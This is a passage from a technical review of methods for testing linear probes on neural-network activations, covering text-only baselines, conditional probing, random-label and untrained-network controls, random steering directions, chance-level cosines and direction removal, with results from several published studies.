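| Probe, once accuracy levels off | about 90% |

The TF-IDF classifier scores 56 points above guessing, compared with 73 for the probe. Questions at each level tend to use particular verbs, such as "define" for remembering and "design" for creating. The probe's extra 17 points are still a clear gain. The probes mostly confused neighbouring levels, while the text-only classifiers' mistakes were more scattered.

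A tougher test uses requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) classified requests by three yes-or-no properties: whether answering needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, such as making a booking. They trained on 1,600 requests, 200 for each of the eight combinations, and tested on 920 others. They also had GPT-5 write 220 requests that were each misleading about one property. In one, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need to check live inventory, but the request already contains the answer.

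| Method | 920 ordinary requests, all three properties right | 220 misleading requests, all three right | 220 misleading requests, targeted property right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF on words and pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% | 61.8% |
| Words plus character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% | 62.3% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% | 62.3% |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% | 79.1% |

On the targeted property, the probe gets 174 of the 220 requests right and the best text-only classifiers get 137. Another language model screened the requests, and the researchers fixed the set before any testing, so they didn't pick requests because a text-only classifier failed on them. That makes the result more convincing than a test that removes the words a TF-IDF classifier weights most heavily. The probe's lead on all three properties grows from 8 points to 22, but its accuracy drops by a third, so it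 also depended on the wording.

How far a probe outperforms text-only classifiers depends on the dataset as much as on the probe. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. For example, one safe prompt asks about killing a Python process (a running program), and its unsafe counterpart asks about killing a person. On held-out types of prompt, probes on four base models scored 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC above the best text-only classifier. Tsatsos then trained probes and text-only classifiers on all 450 prompts and tested them on OR-Bench, which other people had written using a different method. There, the probes led by 0.03 to 0.20. For Llama-3.1-8B, the lead shrank from 0.18 to 0.03, and the probe flagged 35% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

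### Reporting the gain

The usual measure is the probe's score minus the best text-only score on the same test examples. Using the best score matters because it is easy to build a weak baseline by accident. Raimondi and Gabbrielli's lead was 17 points, but it would have been 28 if they had compared against sentence embeddings alone.

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) follow this practice in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*. They sorted the steps in models' written solutions to maths problems into eight kinds, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic, with up to 300 training and 60 test examples of each. On Qwen3-8B, their probes had an average AUROC of 0.937, against 0.849 for the better of the word-count and TF-IDF baselines and 0.718 for a baseline using the step's position in the solution. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the solutions, so this is another case where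 the text contains the answer and the baselines measure how easily a simple classifier can extract it.

A fair baseline also needs the same text as the probe. Jeong and colleagues blocked the model's access to earlier steps and found that activations at the start of a step depend on what came before. A classifier given only the current step's words therefore has less information than a probe at the same place.

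Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, reports every result as the probe's best accuracy minus that of the strongest of four baselines built from features of the question. On 784 factual questions, probes on Qwen3-1.7B predicted whether the model would answer correctly only 2.4 points better than the strongest baseline. The gain was 7.4 points for predicting whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly, on the 549 questions where it did one or the other. Kazei notes that the expected gain is slightly above zero even if activations add nothing, because the probe's score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of only four. Choosing the layer on separate validation data would avoid this bias.

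### What subtraction misses

Subtracting two scores can hide what the activations contribute. Suppose we want to label 100 words in a text as nouns or verbs. For 80 of them, the word alone determines the label. The other 20, such as "run", are nouns as often as verbs. The text-only score is +1 for a definite noun, −1 for a definite verb and 0, which means guessing, for an ambiguous word. Suppose the score from the activations is always correct for the ambiguous words, at +1 or −1, and 0 for the rest.

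| Input to the classifier | Clear words right (of 80) | Ambiguous words right (of 20) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 80 | 10 | 90% |
| Activation only | 40 | 20 | 60% |
| Both, scores added | 80 | 20 | 100% |

Subtraction gives 60 − 90 = −30 points, as if the activations were useless. Yet they resolve every case that the words leave open.

Hewitt and colleagues' remedy is conditional probing. They train one probe on the baseline's features together with the activation, and another on the baseline's features alone:

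conditional gain = score(baseline + activation) − score(baseline)

In the example this is 100 − 90 = 10 points. With unlimited data, the conditional gain can't be smaller than the plain difference, because the combined probe could always ignore the baseline. For the Bloom questions, the conditional gain is therefore in principle at least 17 points, the plain difference, and could reach 27 if the two sources together classified everything correctly. With limited data, the extra inputs can cause overfitting. One way to reduce this is to replace them with a single input, the text-only classifier's score, computed for each training example by a classifier that didn't train on it.

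Hewitt and colleagues used the model's own context-free word vectors as the baseline and measured gains in bits, a score that is higher when a probe gives the right label a higher probability. In ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers above its word vectors, the gain for parts of speech was 0.20 bits in the first layer and 0.16 in the second when calculated by subtraction, and 0.22 and 0.20 when calculated by conditioning. Half of the apparent decline between the layers was therefore information that the word vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, a larger model, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers, but the part that the word vectors couldn't supply lasted much longer. Conditioning didn't change RoBERTa's pattern for names and sentiment.

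### Ties and wins

A tie between a probe and a text-only baseline doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. In Lee and Kondor's data, every jailbreak contains a telltale word, so a model that represents jailbreaking very well and one that doesn't represent it at all could produce equally good probes. Distinguishing the two requires examples in which the words alone don't predict the concept, such as clean twins or XSTest's paired prompts.

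A win is also open to more than one reading. Networks learn to represent grammar, topic and paraphrase because these help to predict text, and a linear classifier with such features can learn many labels that play no part in the model's own processing. Sentence embeddings are a partial control, since they too are general features from a trained network, but they did worse than TF-IDF on the Bloom questions. That may be because they mostly capture what a text is about, and questions at different levels can share a topic. Beating them therefore doesn't rule out that the probed model simply has richer features for text. (Untrained networks serve as a control for a different problem, how much a probe can extract from random features.)

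Even when a probe outperforms a text-only classifier, this does not show that the model uses the information. Choo and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to classify the ordinary requests, with four worked examples in the prompt. It got all three properties right 68% of the time, compared with 94% for the probe. They did not test whether the model uses the same information when it chooses a tool. Raimondi and Gabbrielli intervened on the activations by adding the difference between the average activations for two levels. But they mainly measured success by the level a probe then read from the activations, which could be expected to change even if the model's answers did not. They examined the answers only informally, and stronger interventions often produced repetitive text.

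Kazei's refusal probe shows how an intervention can help identify what a probe detects when it outperforms a text-only classifier. The ten words that the probe's direction promoted most in the model's output were all versions of "as", the usual start of "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei shifted the activations along a version of this direction for 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. With a shift of 0.9 times the activation's average length, 97% of the new answers began with refusal wording, but only 30% ended up as refusals. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations produced about the same share of refusals. Beyond the information in the question, the probe mainly detected how the model was about to start its sentence, which falls short of detecting an awareness of not knowing the answer.

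## Random controls and rival directions

A text-only baseline removes the network from the experiment. Researchers can also keep the network and randomize another part of the experiment to see how much of the result remains. Four such controls are common, and each tests a different explanation for a good score.

| Control | What is random | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | The label of each word, which then stays fixed | The probe memorised the answers |
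| Untrained network | The network's weights | The network passes the words along and the probe does the rest |
| Directions from random examples | Which examples count as the concept | Any direction found this way would affect the output as much |
| Random steering direction | Where the push points | Any push this strong would change the output |

### Random labels

Suppose we train a probe to label words as nouns, verbs or one of 43 other parts of speech. The activation for "run" probably identifies the word, so the probe could memorize each word's label even if the network didn't distinguish nouns from verbs.

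Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can do this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it wherever the word occurred, so every "run" might count as a preposition. No network could have learned these labels in advance, and a probe can only memorise them. They called the gap between the two scores selectivity:

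selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

These are their results for the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 97.2 − 80.6 = 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the larger network adds 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 on the random ones, so the gain on the real labels could easily come from memorising. The linear probe's 71% on random labels shows how much it can memorise, but it may have learned the real labels quite differently, so selectivity can't show how much of a score comes from memorising. Selectivity is mainly useful for comparing probes or layers, because no threshold for a good value has been agreed.

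A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same every time the word occurs, whereas shuffling the labels could give "run" a different one each time. Shuffling leaves nothing to learn, so accuracy on new text should fall to chance. That makes it a good check for mistakes such as test examples leaking into the training set, but it doesn't measure memorisation, as a control task does when the test words also occur in training. When every test example is a new city, memorising city names doesn't help, so accuracy on a control task would be at chance by design.

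### Untrained networks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the same research, points out that nobody would say a camera had learned to recognise objects because a classifier can recognise them in its pictures. A network with random weights is a bit like that camera. It mixes each word with its neighbours without having learned anything about language.

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compares trained and untrained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The probes had 1,000 hidden units and predicted parts of speech. The table shows accuracies for the first layer above the word vectors. The last column gives the accuracy of a baseline that assigns each word its most common label in the training data.

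| Share of labelled data used | Untrained | Trained on 63 million sentences | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 96.0% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 81.8% |

Training the network adds only 3 points when the probe is trained on all the data, but 20 points when it is trained on 1% of the data, where the untrained network does worse than the simple baseline. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their labels. To check, they trained probes to name the neighbouring words, and the probes did better on untrained networks than on any trained one.

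The amount of labelled data therefore limits how informative the control is. It also helps to combine the control with random labels. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe for parts of speech was only 0.3 points more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on an untrained version (96.6% to 96.3%). That gap alone would suggest that training added almost no information about parts of speech. But selectivity, the accuracy on real labels minus the accuracy on random ones, was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained version. Individual words were harder to identify from the trained layer, so its probe must have relied more on other information.

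### Neighbouring words as a rival explanation

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, doubt that such controls can show whether a network encodes grammatical structure. They trained probes to predict the previous and next words from single activations in BERT, a 2018 language model. The probes chose from a vocabulary of 8,282 words and predicted the next word correctly up to 62% of the time and the previous word up to 51%. When given just the word vectors, the probes were right about 12% of the time.

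A probe might itself learn grammar from the neighbouring words it can read from the activation. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that no standard control rules this out. Random labels test only for memorisation, and plain word vectors contain no information about neighbouring words. Activations from untrained networks do contain this information, but the trained network may store it in a form that the probe can use more easily.

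The effect of restricting the training data depends on the baseline. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, scarce data widened a trained network's lead over an untrained one. But when the task was to name the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's sixth layer did worse than its word vectors with up to 1,024 training examples.

The objection is convincing against the claim that a network has learned grammar as linguists describe it. It is weaker against the claim that training made a property easier to read, which is how Kunz and Kuhlmann themselves suggest interpreting probes. A text-only classifier given the same neighbouring words can directly test part of their alternative explanation.

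### Directions from random examples

The sensitivity score of Kim and colleagues is the share of a class's photographs for which a small step along the direction raises the class's score. They refit the direction many times and used a t-test to check whether the average sensitivity score differed from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) uses a better reference point, the average score of directions trained to separate one random set of pictures from another. It compares this with the average score of 30 directions trained for each concept.

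The value 0.5 is a poor reference for two reasons. First, all the refits share the same concept pictures. Even a fixed set of 50 random pictures has quirks, which recur in every refit and can push the scores consistently to one side. Second, enough refits will make even a tiny shift significant. If the average is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the t-statistic is 1.1 with 30 refits and 4.5 with 500.

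A single random direction can also score far from 0.5. In the last layer before a linear output, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so every direction scores exactly 0 or 1, and about half of random directions score 1. The effect is weaker in earlier layers but may not disappear. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports that the t-test underestimates how much scores vary by chance.

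Its remedy is a permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times and computes a new direction each time. If k of n shuffles give a score at least as extreme as the real one, a standard formula for the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

With 500 shuffles, p can't be lower than 0.002. If a researcher tests 50 layers and corrects for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 50, p must be below 0.001, which takes at least 1,000 shuffles.

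A significant score still gives little information about the size of the effect because, as *α-TCAV* (2026) notes, the test measures how common positive effects are. A score of 0.5 could mean that stripes have no effect, or that they strongly raise the zebra score for half the photographs and strongly lower it for the rest.

### Random pushes

Steering a language model strongly enough in any direction changes what it writes, so a steering experiment needs to show that the chosen direction matters. The usual control is a random direction of the same length. Shafran and Geva found that models are less sensitive to random directions, which makes this control too easy to beat. Sadeghi and Becker instead matched the random direction to the concept direction by their side effects on unrelated text, which allows stronger steering along the random direction.

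They used this control for the concept "unknown", with 4,000 factual questions. Each model gave a main answer and five sampled ones, and could say "I don't know". An error counted as uncertain if none of the six answers was correct and the main answer recurred in at most two of the samples. It counted as confident if the main answer recurred in at least four samples. The table shows how many percentage points steering added to the share of "I don't know" answers.

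| Model | Uncertain errors, difference in means | Uncertain errors, random direction | Confident errors, difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 44 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen | 30 | 9 | 4 |
| Gemma | 18 | 1 | 2 |

The difference in means added 37, 21 and 17 points more than the random push did. It also affected uncertain errors much more than confident ones, but so does a harder random push, because uncertain answers are easy to change. The difference in means is distinctive because it changes more of these answers than a random push with the same side effect.

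The random control also weakens the evidence that steering towards "unknown" helps a model retrieve facts. For some questions, the model's main answer was wrong but at least one of its sampled answers was correct. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these main answers in the three models, while random pushes corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. There were only 71, 33 and 35 such questions, so these percentages amount to roughly eight corrections from steering against four from random pushes in Llama, and one against three in Gemma.

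Comparing the successful direction with a random one can't show what the successful direction represents. Most of the questions used as examples of "unknown" were ones the model had declined to answer, so the direction may mainly encode that the model is about to decline. It also isn't the only direction that works, since the best detector for "unknown" matched or nearly matched it in two of the three models.

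### How similar two directions are by chance

If two methods or two samples give directions with a cosine of 0.4, the meaning of that number depends on what chance would produce. Suppose v is any direction of length 1, and we rotate the space so that v lies along the first axis. Its cosine with a random direction u of length 1 is then just u's first entry. The squares of u's d entries add up to 1, and none of the entries is special, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean zero and

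standard deviation = 1 / √d

The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.036 in 768 dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096. In 4,096 dimensions, 95% of random pairs have cosines between about −0.03 and 0.03, which means their angles are within two degrees of a right angle.

Directions computed from activations can align more than this without representing the same concept, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. If all the variation were spread evenly over 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, the chance cosines would have a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1.

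Shared examples raise the chance level much further. Take two differences in means that use the same positive examples and different negatives. Let D be the squared length of the true difference, and s the squared length of the sampling error in each mean. In a space with many dimensions, independent errors are almost at right angles, so

cosine with shared positives ≈ (D + s) / (D + 2s)

cosine with no shared examples ≈ D / (D + 2s)

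If the concept makes no difference to the activations, D is zero, so the second cosine is 0 but the first is 0.5. In ResNet-50, Schmalwasser and colleagues kept the concept pictures fixed and got a cosine of 0.82 between differences in means. By these formulas, also changing the concept pictures would have lowered it to 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64. Their SVM refits had a cosine of 0.40. If an SVM behaves like an average, the shared concept pictures alone should give 0.5, so the lower value is further reason to suspect the solver.

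### Refitting on fresh samples

A fair test of stability uses new examples on both sides:

1. Split the positive examples randomly into two halves, and do the same with the negatives.
2. Compute a direction from each half with the same settings, and take the cosine between the two.
3. Repeat with other splits, and report the average and the spread.
4. Repeat everything with shuffled labels to find the chance level for this dataset.

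Researchers often redraw only the negative examples, because random pictures are easy to get. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) analyses this case mathematically and tests it on images, text, tables and multimodal data. With N random examples, the variance of the direction is roughly proportional to 1/N, so ten times as many examples make the typical error about three times smaller. This holds for logistic regression, SVMs and the difference in means.

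As random images are added, the direction settles on one that fits the particular set of concept examples, and more random images won't correct for quirks in that set. Wenkmann and Garreau cite Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), who found that directions for the same concept could have low cosine similarity when they came from different datasets.

The sensitivity scores may not stabilize even when the direction is stable. A photograph for which the concept has no effect can switch between a positive and a negative result after a tiny change in the direction. Wenkmann and Garreau show that such photographs can keep the score's variance from shrinking as N grows. Averaging the scores of several independent runs reduces this variance.

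### Directions trained without the concept

A direction can be stable across samples and still represent the wrong thing. If nearly all the horses stand in grass, every sample will yield a similar mixture of horse and grass. The object probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues seem to have had this problem. They trained second probes on positive examples that lacked the object but that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing it. Across 148 objects, the second probes were 74% accurate, compared with 81% for the first.

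The directions were similar too, with an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms. The researchers conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on features that merely correlate with the object. Comparison with a random direction would not have revealed this, because its accuracy would have been near 50% and the horse probe would have beaten it easily using the grass alone.

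The cosine of 0.62 is probably inflated, however. The researchers trained both probes against the same negative pictures, and sharing a set of examples can by itself produce a cosine of 0.5 between differences in means. They also chose the second probe's positives because the first probe scored them highly, which makes the two directions more similar. A useful control would start with two random sets of pictures without horses, run the same two steps and measure the cosine. The shared negatives don't inflate the accuracies, because those were measured on new pictures.

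Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tested the directions on pictures with random new backgrounds. One of their methods trained the direction to respond only inside the outline of each object.

| Direction | Original backgrounds | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Difference in means | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Trained with object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% |

The new backgrounds make the pictures look unnatural, which could make any detector perform worse. But the direction trained with outlines lost only 4 points while logistic regression lost 28, so most of logistic regression's loss seems to come from relying on the background. The difference in means did no better than logistic regression.

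Still, the directions encode more than background scenery. A small step along the "dog" direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with near 50% for most other classes.

One possible fix is to subtract the unwanted part. If v is the ordinary direction and f the one trained without the object, both of length 1, the corrected direction is v − (v · f) f. For "car", this made roads and vegetation much less prominent in synthetic images designed to match the direction. If f also contains part of the car itself, the subtraction removes that too.

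### Removing a direction

Several directions can detect a concept equally well without resembling each other. Suppose four entries of the activation are each 1 higher on average when the concept is present, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The directions (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are at right angles, but each has an AUROC of 0.84, so finding one of them is not evidence against the other.

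A removal test looks for such rivals. For a direction v of length 1, we replace each activation a with

a − (v · a) v

which sets its score along v to zero. Then we train a new probe on the result. If the new probe still detects the concept, v was not the only direction that carried it. In the four-entry example, removing (1, 1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 0, 1, 1) untouched, and with it an AUROC of 0.84.

The direction that best detects a concept can be a poor choice for removing it. In the earlier example with French cities and fame, the difference in means was (1, 0) and the Fisher discriminant was (1, −0.9).

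| Direction removed | Its own AUROC | Best linear AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher discriminant | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Difference in means | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Removing the discriminant leaves part of the gap between the class means, which a new probe can detect, whereas removing the difference in means closes the gap. Every linear score then has the same average in both classes, and for Gaussian classes with equal covariance no linear probe can do better than chance.

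Removing the difference-in-means direction makes the two groups' means equal on the examples used to compute it. This would happen with any labels, including random ones, so it isn't evidence that the direction is the concept's true direction. On fresh examples a gap usually remains, because the two means were estimates. A nonlinear probe may also find other differences between the groups. Testing whether the model relied on the direction requires comparing its answers after that direction is removed with its answers after a random direction is removed.

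### Properties the model doesn't need

Models can also contain information that their task gives them no reason to use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one set of networks, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense was useless for the task.

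The researchers then trained probes to tell past from present tense. The table shows the results for an LSTM that averages its activations over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Starting word vectors | Trained on mixed tenses | Trained on the past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on other text | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Random | 63.8% | 63.1% |

Accuracy barely changed when the networks had no need to represent tense. Most of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors, since accuracy dropped by about 20 points without them. But even networks that started from random vectors and were trained only on the past tense stayed 13 points above guessing.

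Ravichander and colleagues then built an artificial task to rule out any effect of earlier training. A network had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. Half of the strings also had a c at a random later position, which was irrelevant to the task. Probes still detected the c well above chance. With fewer hidden units, the network did its task just as well, but the probes became less accurate. Spare capacity in the activations seems to be partly why irrelevant information survives. These networks had at most 600 hidden units, while the activations of the language models described here have thousands of entries.
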